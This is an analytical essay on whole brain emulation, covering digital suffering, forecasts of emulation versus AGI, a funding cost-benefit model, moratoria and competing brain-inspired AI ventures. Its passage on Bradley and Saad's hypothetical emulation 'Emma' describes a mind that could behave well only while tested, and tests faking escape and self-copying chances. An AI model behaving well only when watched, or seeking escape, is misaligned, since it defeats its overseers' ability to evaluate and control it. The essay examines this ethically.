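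An AI designer might be able to leave out one of Metzinger's conditions for suffering, but an emulation researcher is trying to copy whatever the brain does. An emulated person who experienced every pain as a mere representation would no longer be much like the original. Freezing an emulation so that it cannot form new memories would not solve the problem either, because none of the conditions requires long-term memory. A person who cannot form new memories can still have a toothache.

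*The problem of artificial suffering*, a largely sympathetic critique, finds three possible weaknesses in Metzinger's argument: he says too little about why ordinary AI development would produce consciousness, does not specify which research the ban would cover, and overlooks the possibility that conscious machines would have good experiences. The first matters little for emulation, because an accurate emulation would copy whatever makes a brain conscious, provided software can be conscious at all. The second is more serious. A microscopist who maps a mouse brain is not trying to create consciousness but may know that someone else could use the map to emulate the mouse, so it is unclear whether the ban would cover the mapping.

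How much the possible good experiences matter depends partly on one's ethics. Metzinger gives priority to reducing suffering over increasing happiness. Somebody who weighs them equally might welcome emulations, since a copied volunteer with friends, interesting work and no illness could have an excellent life. This is a good objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a temporary ban, because the good lives could begin later, whereas nobody can undo past suffering. Delay would most harm people who hope to survive as emulations and will die before the technology exists, although brain preservation might let some of them wait.

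Another objection, in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024), is that the argument rests on a category error. If the alleged error is applying to machines a concept that fits living creatures, it would be hardest to establish for emulation, because emulation reproduces the processes that accompany suffering in those creatures.

The premise about irreversible harm fits early research rather poorly. As long as each copy needs 20,000 linked chips, its operator can stop it and nobody else can easily restart it. The harm becomes much harder to reverse once copies are cheap to run and somebody has stolen or published the file.

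### Restricting the science of consciousness

A more sweeping proposal would restrict the neuroscience of consciousness. Its proponent argues that building a reliable consciousness detector would require knowing how consciousness works, and that people could use this knowledge to create vast numbers of suffering programs. Under the proposal, governments would monitor the research as they monitor biology that could help someone make a weapon, and scientists would not publish the most dangerous results. The proponent puts the chance of anyone ever creating artificial consciousness at only 2%, but considers the possible suffering too great to ignore.

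Metzinger acknowledges a similar danger in his own plan. The research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be the first to produce it, and a cruel person could use a good theory of suffering to cause more. He still wants the research, and he seems to be right about emulation, because somebody could create a suffering emulation without any theory of consciousness by copying a brain accurately enough. If governments restricted the theory, emulation researchers could do just as much harm but would be less able to notice it.

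Sandberg doubts that reasoning alone can settle whether software suffers. He expects researchers to learn something philosophically relevant once they can ask a human emulation whether it is conscious and in pain. But a faithful copy of a person who would say yes will also say yes, because it reproduces the causes of the answer whether or not it feels anything. A sincere "no" from an otherwise accurate copy would be more informative. Anyone who waits for certainty before running a human emulation may therefore wait forever, and running one might not provide certainty either.

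### When safety requires mistreatment

Even if researchers knew an emulation was conscious, they might not be able to make it safe while treating it well. Bradley and Saad imagine a company that builds Emma, an emulation based on scans of thousands of volunteers. She starts as an incoherent average of their brains. Engineers adjust her by trial and error, taking her through states that resemble dreaming or psychosis. They then test her, correct her values and sell her labour.

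Bradley and Saad present ten ethical challenges, each based on a wrong the company plausibly commits: wrongful creation, destruction, infliction of suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. The company would have to answer all ten to justify its treatment of Emma.

Deception shows the conflict most clearly. If Emma knows that she is being tested, she can behave well until the company releases her, which makes the test much less useful. The engineers therefore make her believe that she has already escaped, give her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies, and erase her memory afterwards. The company also has a reason to keep her unsure whether she is still being tested after her release, so that she never feels safe to misbehave.

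The company also deletes many copies of Emma. It cannot easily claim self-defence, because many of the copies pose no immediate threat and the company created whatever danger the others pose. Backups might prevent some of these deaths, but the company would then need a plan for a growing number of stored people. Resets are harder to judge. Sandberg suggests that an emulation restored from a backup undergoes only a partial death, losing the memories it has formed since the backup was made. That loss might be small if the backup is an hour old, but terrible if it is ten years old.

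Some tests also work only if they are painful. Users may mistreat Emma, so the engineers put her through betrayal, social exclusion and bereavement to see whether her values survive. They would learn less about her behavior under real hardship from a gentler test.

Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds, and that developers should wait until they can resolve these problems. They do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

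The company might reply that Emma's life is good overall and that she would never have existed without the tests. Bradley and Saad answer with a point from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, that supporting a colleague's pay rise does not justify punching her in the nose. Giving pleasure to one copy also does nothing for a copy the company has deleted.

The company could also argue that a less ethical rival would treat emulations worse. Bradley and Saad think this reasoning is self-fulfilling, because companies that act on it create the race they fear. This is a fair criticism of the industry as a whole, but emulated minds could still end up worse off if only the careful developers stopped and a rival went ahead.

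Emma also differs from the emulations many researchers hope to create because she is not a copy of any particular person. Much of her mistreatment comes from the long process of making her coherent and correcting her values. A faithful copy of a decent adult should need much less correction.

A faithful copy would also remember volunteering. Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma could give informed consent, since the company must hide so much from her. But a volunteer could agree before the scan to a period of unannounced tests, much as people join psychology experiments knowing that the researchers may mislead them. Faithful copying would still only reduce the conflict, because the agreement would be worth much less if the copy could not later withdraw, and a project worried about safety might refuse to release it.

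### How much suffering, and how soon

Bradley and Saad argue that even a 1% chance that emulations have moral interests makes the expected harm enormous. In their story, copies of a character named Emma live through about ten billion years of subjective time in the last stage of testing alone. That is far beyond present hardware. By djbinder's figures, the world's 40 million AI chips could run at most 2,000 human emulations at five times human speed, or 10,000 years of experience per calendar year. At that rate, the last stage of Emma's testing would take a million calendar years.

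The table shows how the possible harm grows as chips become more plentiful and each copy needs less computing power. It assumes the worst case, in which every copy that can suffer does so all the time, and holds the copies' speed at five times that of a human.

| AI chips in the world | Chips per copy | Years of experience per calendar year | Expected years of suffering at 1% odds | Expected years of suffering at 50% odds |
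|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 400 million | 20,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 400 million | 20 | 100 million | 1 million | 50 million |

Even the smallest of these figures would represent a serious wrong, but most of the danger comes after copies become cheap to make. Governments would find it easier to set standards before then, while no large industry depended on using emulations as tools.

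Emulated mice could become numerous much sooner. A mouse has about 1/1,200 as many neurons as a person, so if computing needs rise in proportion to neurons, each emulated mouse would need about 16 chips. One per cent of today's chips could run nearly 25,000 emulated mice.

Supporters hope that such animals could replace living ones in laboratories. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) describes an emulation as the ideal lab animal, and Harvard Political Review's *Minds that May Matter* mentions the prospect of studying thousands of virtual animals instead of dozens of real ones. The larger numbers could defeat the purpose. Suppose that N emulated animals replace n living ones, that q is the chance that the emulations can suffer, and that s is the share of the suffering that remains after virtual painkillers. Replacement reduces expected suffering only if

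q × s × N < n

If 5,000 emulated mice replaced 50 living ones, expected suffering would fall only if the probability that the copies can suffer, multiplied by the share of suffering left after painkillers, were below 1%. If that probability were 50%, the painkillers would have to remove more than 98% of the suffering. Replacing mice one for one would reduce expected suffering even without painkillers, as long as there was some chance that the copies felt nothing. But as Sandberg noted in a talk that io9 reported, researchers will probably have to experiment on living animals to develop accurate emulations.

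### Conditions for running an emulation

The concern about emulated minds applies only when somebody runs an emulation, so it gives no reason to stop scanning dead brains or modelling single neurons. A donor worried only about digital suffering could even fund functional models of learning, the research most likely to trouble somebody who fears brain-inspired AI. A donor with both worries would have to restrict both this earlier research and the running of emulations.

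For animal emulations, funders could require a licence for each vertebrate project, virtual painkillers wherever possible and a limit on the number of copies. They could also require the program to pause automatically if its activity resembled that of an animal in severe distress, which no laboratory can do for a living mouse. This safeguard would be less reliable for a badly flawed emulation, because its activity might not resemble any state that neuroscientists recognise.

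Human emulations would need legal protection as well, since whoever controlled the computer would control their bodies, surroundings and survival. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, compares creating one to accepting a genie's offer to turn a frozen embryo into a child. The child would have a good chance of a decent life, but you would control an implant that could change its personality or kill it. Accepting seems permissible if everybody always acts justly, and clearly wrong if nearly everybody is cruel. For people in between, Chomanski thinks the answer depends on whether institutions can stop them from abusing their power.

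He prefers several competing institutions to one central authority. An emulation that can get what it needs from many independent providers is less vulnerable to any one of them. This would be difficult at first, when few organisations could supply 20,000 linked chips. Moving the emulation between providers would also create more chances to steal it.

To support Metzinger's complete ban, a funder would also have to believe that no safeguards could make the risk acceptable until scientists have a much better theory of suffering. A funder who rejects that belief could still refuse to pay for running a human emulation until the law protects it and someone has set aside money to care for failed copies. That funder could continue to support the mapping of mouse brains.

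## Whether emulation could arrive in time to matter

Most of the benefits and dangers of emulation depend on when it arrives. If AGI comes decades before emulation, no emulated researcher will help to align it, and donors who funded emulation for that reason will have wasted their money. But emulation may also be less of a worry in that case, because a finished emulation is unlikely to be what upsets the balance of power, and knowledge from unfinished emulations cannot hasten an AGI that already exists.

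The argument that emulation would arrive too late to matter applies more strongly to its benefits than to its dangers, because the dangers could come from partial emulations, which should arrive well before the whole emulations needed for the benefits. How much more strongly depends on when each arrives, which is very uncertain.

### Forecasts of the first human emulation

The most detailed recent forecast is in Schons's 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*. Schons expects the first convincing emulation of a mouse brain in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and of a human brain by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. Schons calls these figures optimistic. Costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, arriving between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

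The forecast also depends on somebody first emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a larval zebrafish's. Schons thinks this could happen within three to eight years, for about $100 million. The virtual fly of March 2026 does not meet this condition because, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), it "cannot form a memory".

Schons's optimism comes mostly from the falling cost of brain maps. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $7–21 billion in human proofreading alone. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million. One reason is PATHFINDER, a Google program that reduces human proofreading about eightyfold. Another is a method of labelling each neuron with its own combination of proteins, so that software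 can tell neighbouring cells apart. But scaling the mouse estimate up to a first human map still gives about $100 billion, which is more than Schons's budget for the entire first emulation, so the forecast assumes that costs will keep falling.

Recording living brains is a bigger obstacle. In the 1980s, researchers could take about a thousand measurements of single neurons a second. They can now take 20 million, by recording a million neurons 20 times a second. By Schons's figures, recording a whole human brain would take 17.2 trillion a second. At the average pace of the past 40 years, researchers would reach that rate in about 55 years. Schons hopes to avoid the problem by inferring how a large brain behaves from its structure and molecules, but describes this approach as speculative, and emulation in the late 2040s looks plausible only if it works.

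Sandberg's 2014 simulation gave later dates. In the runs where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% fell before 2040, or 10% with a second set of data on computing power. Computers never became powerful enough in a fifth of all runs, or in about half with the second data set.

Two of Sandberg's assumptions need updating, and the updates shift the forecast dates in opposite directions. Computing power was the last requirement to be met in many of the futures Sandberg modelled, but the world probably has enough chips already, so the dates should be earlier. Sandberg also assumed that an industrial effort to scan brains would begin at some point in the 30 years after 2014. Twelve of those years have passed, and one of the larger efforts under way, a US government programme, aims to scan only a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028,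 so the dates should be later on that count.

### Why AGI will probably come first

AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made major gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work, and that people hailed it as a "generational leap" towards AGI.

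djbinder's memo, written earlier in 2026, expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Benson-Tilsen, who thinks it is probably more than 20 years away, is unusual among people who worry about it. The table converts these forecasts into approximate dates.

| Milestone | Expected date | Who expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate emulation of a fly or larval fish | 2029–2034 | Schons |
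| AGI | 2031–2036 | djbinder |
| Convincing mouse emulation | 2030s, perhaps 2040s | Schons |
| AGI | After 2046 | Benson-Tilsen |
| Human emulation | Late 2040s, perhaps as late as the 2090s | Schons |
| Human emulation | 2053–2080 (middle half of simulated dates) | Sandberg |

Emulations that could make AGI safer would probably arrive even later than Schons's dates for a human emulation. Researchers would have to pool data from many brains, so Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, without any particular person's memories or character. Plans to use emulation for safety usually rely on copying somebody known to be trustworthy, which would take longer. Schons took up the subject mainly in the hope that AI modelled on the brain would share human values, but has become less certain of this as AI progress has sped up.

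Partial emulations are more worrying because they could arrive sooner. If djbinder is right about AGI, accurate models of fly and fish brains could arrive just before it, and a mouse model at about the same time. An AI company could then use whatever those models revealed about learning, while the human emulation that might have made up for the harm would still be decades away. This strengthens the case against funding, though less so if AGI is only two or three years away, because a leak would then have little time to have an effect. If Benson-Tilsen is right about AGI, both the danger and the benefit could arrive in time to matter.

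### How long emulation would take after AGI

AGI could do much of the remaining research, so a human emulation might follow soon after. In a memo, djbinder considers how soon, assuming that AI does all the tracing, analysis and planning almost instantly. That would leave laboratory work, which can go only as fast as the chemistry and the cells allow.

Scanning a human brain would begin with cutting it into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each. With the best published method of expansion microscopy, one microscope images about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so the whole brain would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years. Other microscopes are 56 times faster but don't yet show enough detail. If engineers could combine that speed with the necessary detail, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years. At $250,000 per microscope, the equipment for a one-year scan would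 cost $4 billion, and processing the tissue would require one to two thousand people. A three-month scan would need about four times as much equipment and staff, and the chemical preparation would still take several weeks.

Davidad's 2023 plan required six million microscope-years, 375 times as many. Much of the difference comes from a microscope that nobody has built yet, so the $4 billion estimate could easily be too low.

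The functional model might take longer than the scan. djbinder imagines growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, waiting, and then destroying them to see how their molecules have changed. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed, because nobody has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron. Each batch of cells also needs one to three months to mature before the experiment can start.

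| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3 months | 12 months |
| Emulate a mouse and test it | 2 months | 4 months |
| Scan a human brain | 2 months | 4 months |
| Total | 7 months | 20 months |

These steps can't overlap much. Testing a mouse emulation requires a functional model, and scanning a human brain destroys it, so a responsible project would wait to scan one until the mouse emulation had passed its tests. djbinder puts the best case at about six months, after about $10 billion of spending on equipment, but thinks more than a year is more realistic. A cautious project would also emulate a monkey first. The memo's summary gives an estimate of several years.

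By then the emulation would have to compete with AI systems at least a year more advanced than the first AGI. djbinder estimates that running one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour (range $20,000 to $80,000). A leading AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulated person would take several hours and cost around a million times as much. The chips needed to run one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. djbinder therefore thinks emulations could reduce the risk from AGI only if governments agree to a moratorium on further AI development and it holds long enough for somebody to build them.

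### What $100 million would buy

djbinder estimates the value of spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI arrives. The calculation multiplies the chance that the money makes a decisive difference during a moratorium, the chance that the world is one where this could happen, and the amount of risk at stake.

djbinder starts by guessing how much time all emulation research before AGI would save on the work that remains afterwards, and then credits the donor with a share of that time.

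| Years until AGI | Other spending on emulation by then | Donor's share | Time saved by the whole field | Time saved by the donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 months | 0.25 months |
| 5 | $250 million | 30% | 1 month | 0.3 months |
| 10 | $600 million | 15% | 2 months | 0.3 months |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3% | 3 months | 0.1 months |

The donor saves about 0.3 months, or nine days, in most of these cases. A longer wait gives the field more time to do something useful, but also makes $100 million a smaller part of the total. The first row looks too generous, since djbinder says elsewhere in the memo that the money would have almost no useful effect if AGI were less than five years away, because laboratories could not hire and train people quickly enough.

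Saving nine days matters only if the moratorium would have collapsed during those nine days. Suppose that it has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. Let T be the number of months needed to build an emulation with the donor's help, and Δ the extra months needed without it. The moratorium has to survive for T months and then collapse within the next Δ, which has the probability

e^(−hT) × (1 − e^(−hΔ))

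When Δ is small, this is close to hΔ × e^(−hT). A very stable moratorium makes the first factor small, because emulations would arrive in time anyway. A very fragile one makes the second factor small, because emulations would come too late even with the donor's help. The product is largest when h = 1/T, so that the moratorium lasts on average exactly as long as the work takes. The probability is then

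Δ / (e × T) = 0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

Since the timing is unlikely to be so convenient, djbinder uses 0.3%.

djbinder gives emulations a 10% chance of being useful in principle and, if they are, a 10% chance that world politics would allow a moratorium. Together that makes 1%. In such a world, having emulations before the moratorium broke down would lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, or 1,000 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). The whole calculation is

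0.3% × 1% × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points

for $100 million, or 0.3 basis points per $1 billion. Larger sums do worse, because the field could not absorb them. djbinder expects $1 billion to save only half a month, which would lower the risk by 0.05 basis points in total. A grant of $10 million might save 0.15 months, which makes it five times better value per dollar than $100 million.

The result is only as reliable as the guesses behind it, and some guesses affect it much more than others. The next table shows how the result changes when one or two of them are varied at a time.

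| Change to the memo's figures | Basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| The moratorium has the ideal stability | 0.9 |
| Emulations lower the risk by 30 points instead of 10 | 0.9 |
| The chance of a moratorium is 50% instead of 10% | 1.5 |
| The chance that emulations are useful is 50% instead of 10% | 1.5 |
| The money saves three months instead of 0.3 | 3 |
| Both chances are 50% | 7.5 |

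The two 10% figures and the time saved are the disputable inputs. djbinder argues for the doubt about usefulness on grounds of cost and trustworthiness, but doesn't justify the exact number in detail. The guess about time saved depends on the belief that AI will quickly replace most of what people learn before AGI.

The memo's own estimates also imply that the research could easily do net harm. By its central figure, $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by 0.8 days, which the memo calls negligible. But the estimated benefit, 0.03 basis points, is also negligible, and the harm would cancel it if each year of delay to AGI lowered the risk of catastrophe by only 0.14 percentage points. People who want a moratorium presumably think a year of delay would lower the risk by far more. However, djbinder thinks the most likely speed-up is zero, in which case there would be no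 such harm.

### Pauses that governments might adopt

Support for slowing AI down grew a great deal in 2026, so djbinder's 10% chance of a moratorium might seem too low. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view that AI may soon need to slow down but that no company can do it alone without falling behind.

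The letter asks the US government to support international work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but it does not ask for a pause. Fortune (2026) found its language careful and slightly vague. The blogger thezvi endorses the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and describes it as preparation for future coordination, not a call to change the pace now.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), where he argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation with "speed limits" on AI that helps to build better AI. But Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

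The proposed limits are short. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws partly on Reuters, Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed an early stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Even 90 days is half of djbinder's most optimistic estimate for building an emulation, and a quarter of the 12 months used in the calculation. If the wait has a fixed length, it will end long before a 12-month project does, so saving nine days at the end of the project would not help.

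Several waits in a row would add up to more time, but they would not be a moratorium, because companies would train a stronger model between waits. AI would still be advancing while emulation researchers waited for the neurons in their experiments to mature.

A halt that could last for years would give emulation a much better chance of arriving in time. In 2025 more than 50,000 people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The AI Safety Newsletter described the letter as calling for a moratorium on superintelligence. The table applies djbinder's formula to moratoria of different average lengths, each of which could collapse at any time.

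| Average length of moratorium | Chance that it outlasts a 12-month project | Chance that saving 0.3 months is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.17% |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.91% |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.41% |
| 30 years | 97% | 0.08% |

A long moratorium makes emulations much more likely to arrive before it ends, but it makes early funding less important. If the moratorium lasts 30 years, a project that needs one year can begin after AGI-level help is available and still finish with decades to spare.

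If the halt begins sooner, before AI can do most of the research, people would have to build the emulation largely by themselves, which on Schons's forecast might take 20 years and cost, say, $30 billion. A donor who gave $100 million would pay for a three-hundredth of the work. If this saved a three-hundredth of the time, emulation would arrive 0.8 months sooner, and the chance that this was decisive would be at most 0.12%, which is lower than djbinder's 0.3%.

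Such a donor could still do better than djbinder expects, for two reasons. First, the moratorium would already exist, so the calculation could leave out the 10% chance of getting one. With djbinder's other figures, the best case comes to 1.2 basis points per $1 billion, four times the original estimate. Second, early money might have a disproportionate effect. Schons thinks that spending $100 million on emulating small brains would reveal which data the larger projects need. If that saved a year, the value would rise to about 18 basis points per $1 billion, or 60 times the original estimate.

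This is the most favourable realistic case for funding emulation as a safety measure, but a moratorium might block emulation too. Inspectors looking for forbidden AI projects would watch for large groups of linked chips, and a single emulation needs about 20,000 chips. Governments would have to exempt emulation, and an AI company could then try to use the exemption for brain-inspired AI. Benson-Tilsen would regard much emulation research as a breach of the moratorium in any case.

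### Faster neuroscience and an early start

Some people would reject these forecasts because AI is also speeding up biology. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, 20 years' worth of brain research might also take less time. AI has already lowered proofreading costs.

How far AI could shorten the work depends on how much of it is physical. If the work would take T years without further help, f is the fraction that AI cannot speed up, and AI does the rest s times faster, the new total is

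T × (f + (1 − f) / s)

Suppose a third of a 20-year programme is spent growing cells, preparing tissue and watching animals learn, and AI does everything else ten times faster. The programme would then take eight years. Even infinitely fast AI could not bring it below about six years and eight months. These numbers are illustrative, and Schons doubts that the gains will multiply so neatly through dozens of steps, each of which depends on earlier ones and may fail.

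An eight-year timeline would put human emulation in the mid-2030s, within djbinder's range for AGI. But AI research has far fewer slow physical steps than brain research, so AI systems that sped up brain research would probably speed up AI research more. For emulation to come first, something would have to hold AI back while neuroscience continued. Quick progress in medicine also wouldn't necessarily mean quick progress towards emulation, because a drug can cure a disease without anyone fully understanding how it works.

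A better reply is that slow projects have to start early. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a new effort to model the human brain that plans to spend five years just collecting training data. Schons adds that much of the necessary skill comes from years of practice in the lab. If a moratorium began in 2032 and nobody had yet trained the specialists or built the instruments, emulation researchers might waste most of it.

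djbinder agrees that the work is slow but doubts that an early start would save much. A mouse map made today will be useful later only if it happened to record the right molecules, and researchers can't know which those are until they have a functional model. Building microscopes early would not help much either. A project could build them while it was still studying neurons, so having them in advance wouldn't bring the emulation any closer.

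Early progress on the functional model, especially on plasticity, would bring emulation closer. djbinder calls this the most valuable thing to fund in advance and also the least likely to succeed, since almost nobody works on it and it may need AI close to AGI. It is also the research most useful to a designer of brain-inspired AI. A donor who paid only for maps and microscopes would run much less risk of speeding up AGI but would probably do almost nothing to have emulations ready in time.

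## Whether refusing to fund would change anything when others compete

A donor who decides that emulation research is too dangerous can withhold only their own money. Companies, governments and other donors may pay for the same work, and some of them want the brain's algorithms for AI and have no interest in copying people. By refusing, the donor might give up the benefits of emulation without preventing the harm.

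### Three arguments from competition

People who say that restraint is pointless may mean that others will do the research anyway, so one refusal changes nothing. They may instead mean that careful people should get there first, because somebody will, and careless people would handle the results worse. Or they may mean that a country or company that abstains will fall behind one that doesn't.

The claim that others will do the research anyway is a poor reason to fund it. If somebody else would do the same work at the same time, the donor's decision to fund or refuse makes no difference to the research, and the donor could spend the money on something that nobody else will pay for. A supporter of funding would also have to argue that the donor's project would be better than competing projects.

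The argument that it would be better for careful people to lead the research assumes that they can finish first and that their results will not help everyone else. The argument about falling behind assumes that a rival's gain is a loss for whoever abstains. That is plausible for cheaper AI or better weapons, but much less so for someone who agrees with Benson-Tilsen that AGI would probably kill everyone, since coming second in a race to build it would then be no worse than coming first.

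In *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, warns that foreign competitors are racing to challenge American leadership, and that regulators have become "blind to the costs of inaction". He is discussing science and technology in general, and nobody knows whether emulation will turn into such a race. Eth and colleagues, in a 2013 paper that 80,000 Hours cites, thought this was one of the two greatest uncertainties about the technology's future, and guessed that moderate cooperation was most likely.

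### Who else wants the brain's algorithms

Flourish is a well-funded new competitor that Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon founded in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that investors valued it at $2.5 billion in June. Bezos supplied about a fifth of the $500 million, and Alphabet's investment arm GV also invested. The company says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information, and it hopes to cut that more than tenfold.

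Flourish plans to look for the answer in its own neuroscience laboratory, using electron microscopes and focusing on cortical columns, the small repeating units of the cortex. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* quotes one of its neuroscientists as wanting data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm". The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it wants to sell a continuously learning model for consumer devices. Continuous learning is close to what emulation researchers call plasticity, so Flourish is looking for the same knowledge that Benson-Tilsen fears an emulation project would leak.

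Flourish could also afford to produce the data. Schons estimates that a complete map of a mouse brain would cost a fifth of what Flourish has raised.

Astera, a philanthropic research institute, has a similar aim but a different attitude to secrecy. It announced more than $600 million over ten years for Astera Neuro, led by the neuroscientist Doris Tsao (Astera 2025). Her team will record neural activity on a large scale, look for the basic units from which the brain builds its picture of the world, and test the resulting theory by writing patterns of activity into a brain. Astera hopes the results will provide a new framework for AGI.

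A second Astera team is meant to build that AGI. McCaleb (2026) writes in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* that the team will work closely with Tsao's and has more than $1 billion in committed resources over the decade. He doesn't say whether this includes the earlier $600 million.

Other well-publicised projects compete less directly. The Biological Computing Co. has raised $25 million (Garfinkle, 2026, *Two neurosurgeons just raised $25 million*), but it computes with living brain cells, so it may never need to extract their algorithm. Eon Systems works on emulation, but its emulated fly cannot learn. Private donors are funding the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people. The Transmitter reports that the scans will use magnetic resonance imaging, which measures blood flow, and magnetoencephalography,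 which detects the magnetic fields of active brain tissue. Neither shows individual neurons, so the project is unlikely to reveal how a neuron learns.

Ambitious projects can also fall short. Blue Brain, a brain tissue simulation project that began in 2005, produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals "proved harder to reach than expected", according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025). The European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a budget of roughly €1 billion over ten years, took up related goals.

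### From an essay on alignment to a White House plan

Governments may soon pay for much of the mapping. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published an essay that proposed mapping mammals' reward circuits to help align AI. Byrnes, who had some part in creating the essay, told Benson-Tilsen that a White House document on funding priorities had cited it, and added that he hoped it was wise.

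Byrnes was probably referring to Kratsios's report of 21 July 2026, which includes a memorandum on research priorities. The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics* describes the report's recommendation that industry and universities together map the connections in mammalian brains. The passages it quotes are about medicine and industry. They compare the plan to the Human Genome Project, which made genetic sequencing cheap, and mention depression, addiction and autism. If this is the document Byrnes meant, a proposal written largely for alignment has become, within government, a way to get better returns on research spending. Whoever runs the programme may have no reason to start with the circuits behind kindness, or to keep the cortex out of the published data.

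The plan is still only a recommendation. Agencies had 90 days to say how they would carry out the report's priority practices, and must follow its budget guidance in their fiscal year 2028 requests, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026). The Transmitter's list of core missions for that budget includes AI, fusion and semiconductors, but not brain mapping. Several neuroscientists told the magazine they feared such large programmes would take money from basic research.

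### What one funder's refusal changes

Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so a single grant can fund a large share of the field. At $250,000 a year for a researcher and equipment, $10 million would fund 40 people for a year, equal to at least 8% of the field's current workforce. Estimates of the field's budget vary widely. *The Promise and the Paradox* (2026), an overview on a personal website, gives around $500 million a year, which presumably includes a lot of general neuroscience. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder assumes that others will spend $600 million on emulation over ten years, or $60 million a year.

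The effect of refusing depends on how much the others spend and how much of the missing grant they would replace. Suppose that some result, such as a good model of how neurons learn, needs W dollars' worth of work. Other funders spend R a year, the donor would add g a year, and if the donor refuses, others make up a fraction r of it. Refusing then delays the result by

W / (R + r × g) − W / (R + g)

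Suppose W is $600 million and g is $20 million a year. The upper row of the table counts only djbinder's $60 million a year for emulation. The lower row adds $60 million a year for Astera Neuro and $100 million a year for Flourish, assuming Flourish spends all its money evenly over five years.

| Others' spending per year | Delay if nobody replaces the grant | Delay if others replace half | Delay if others replace 90% |
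|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 30 months | 13 months | 2.3 months |
| $220 million | 2.7 months | 1.3 months | 8 days |

Which row applies depends on what the donor is worried about. The upper row is the better guide to how far a refusal would delay an emulated human, because only emulation researchers are trying to copy a person. Critics fear the discovery of the brain's learning algorithms, which Flourish and Astera Neuro are also looking for, so the lower row better indicates how far a refusal would delay that discovery. A refusal might therefore give up much of the benefit of emulation while preventing little of the harm. This is the best version of the competition argument, and it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks emulation would be valuable.

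However, the table probably overstates the rivals' importance. It treats every dollar as equally likely to produce the result, but some of Flourish's money will go to products, and Blue Brain's record suggests that the rest may buy less than the company hopes. A rival's discovery might also spread less. A company that has spent $500 million on an algorithm has good reason to keep it secret, at least for a while, whereas an academic emulation project would probably publish it for every AI company to use.

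The history of connectomics suggests that refusals to fund may matter early in a field's life. Jeff Lichtman, a Harvard neuroscientist who pioneered the imaging of connectomes, told The Transmitter that connectomics began at universities and would never have existed if everybody had been trying to get rich. Companies joined later and sped it up. If functional models of learning are now as early in their development as wiring maps were then, few others may be ready to replace a donor who withdraws. djbinder says that almost nobody works on plasticity for emulation. One donor's refusal would matter least in mapping, which the US government may soon support on a much larger scale.

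Some researchers who are denied a grant would return to ordinary neuroscience, which Benson-Tilsen considers fairly safe. Others might join Flourish, where their knowledge would contribute directly to AI. A donor should therefore find out where the applicants would go before deciding whether a refusal would do good.

### Careful people doing dangerous work

Benson-Tilsen argues that the existence of Flourish and Astera Neuro does not make emulation research acceptable. He thinks an unusually insightful and determined team could still do harm. It might get surprisingly far with a plan that most people had dismissed, though probably not all the way to an emulation, and AI companies could then take what the team had learned.

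He also has little faith in having "good people do dangerous research" on the grounds that worse people might do it otherwise. Good researchers would not misuse their own ideas, but they cannot control what happens once the ideas are known. He thinks this has happened with AI safety research. He accepts that somebody may find a way to make the approach reliable, but he is sceptical.

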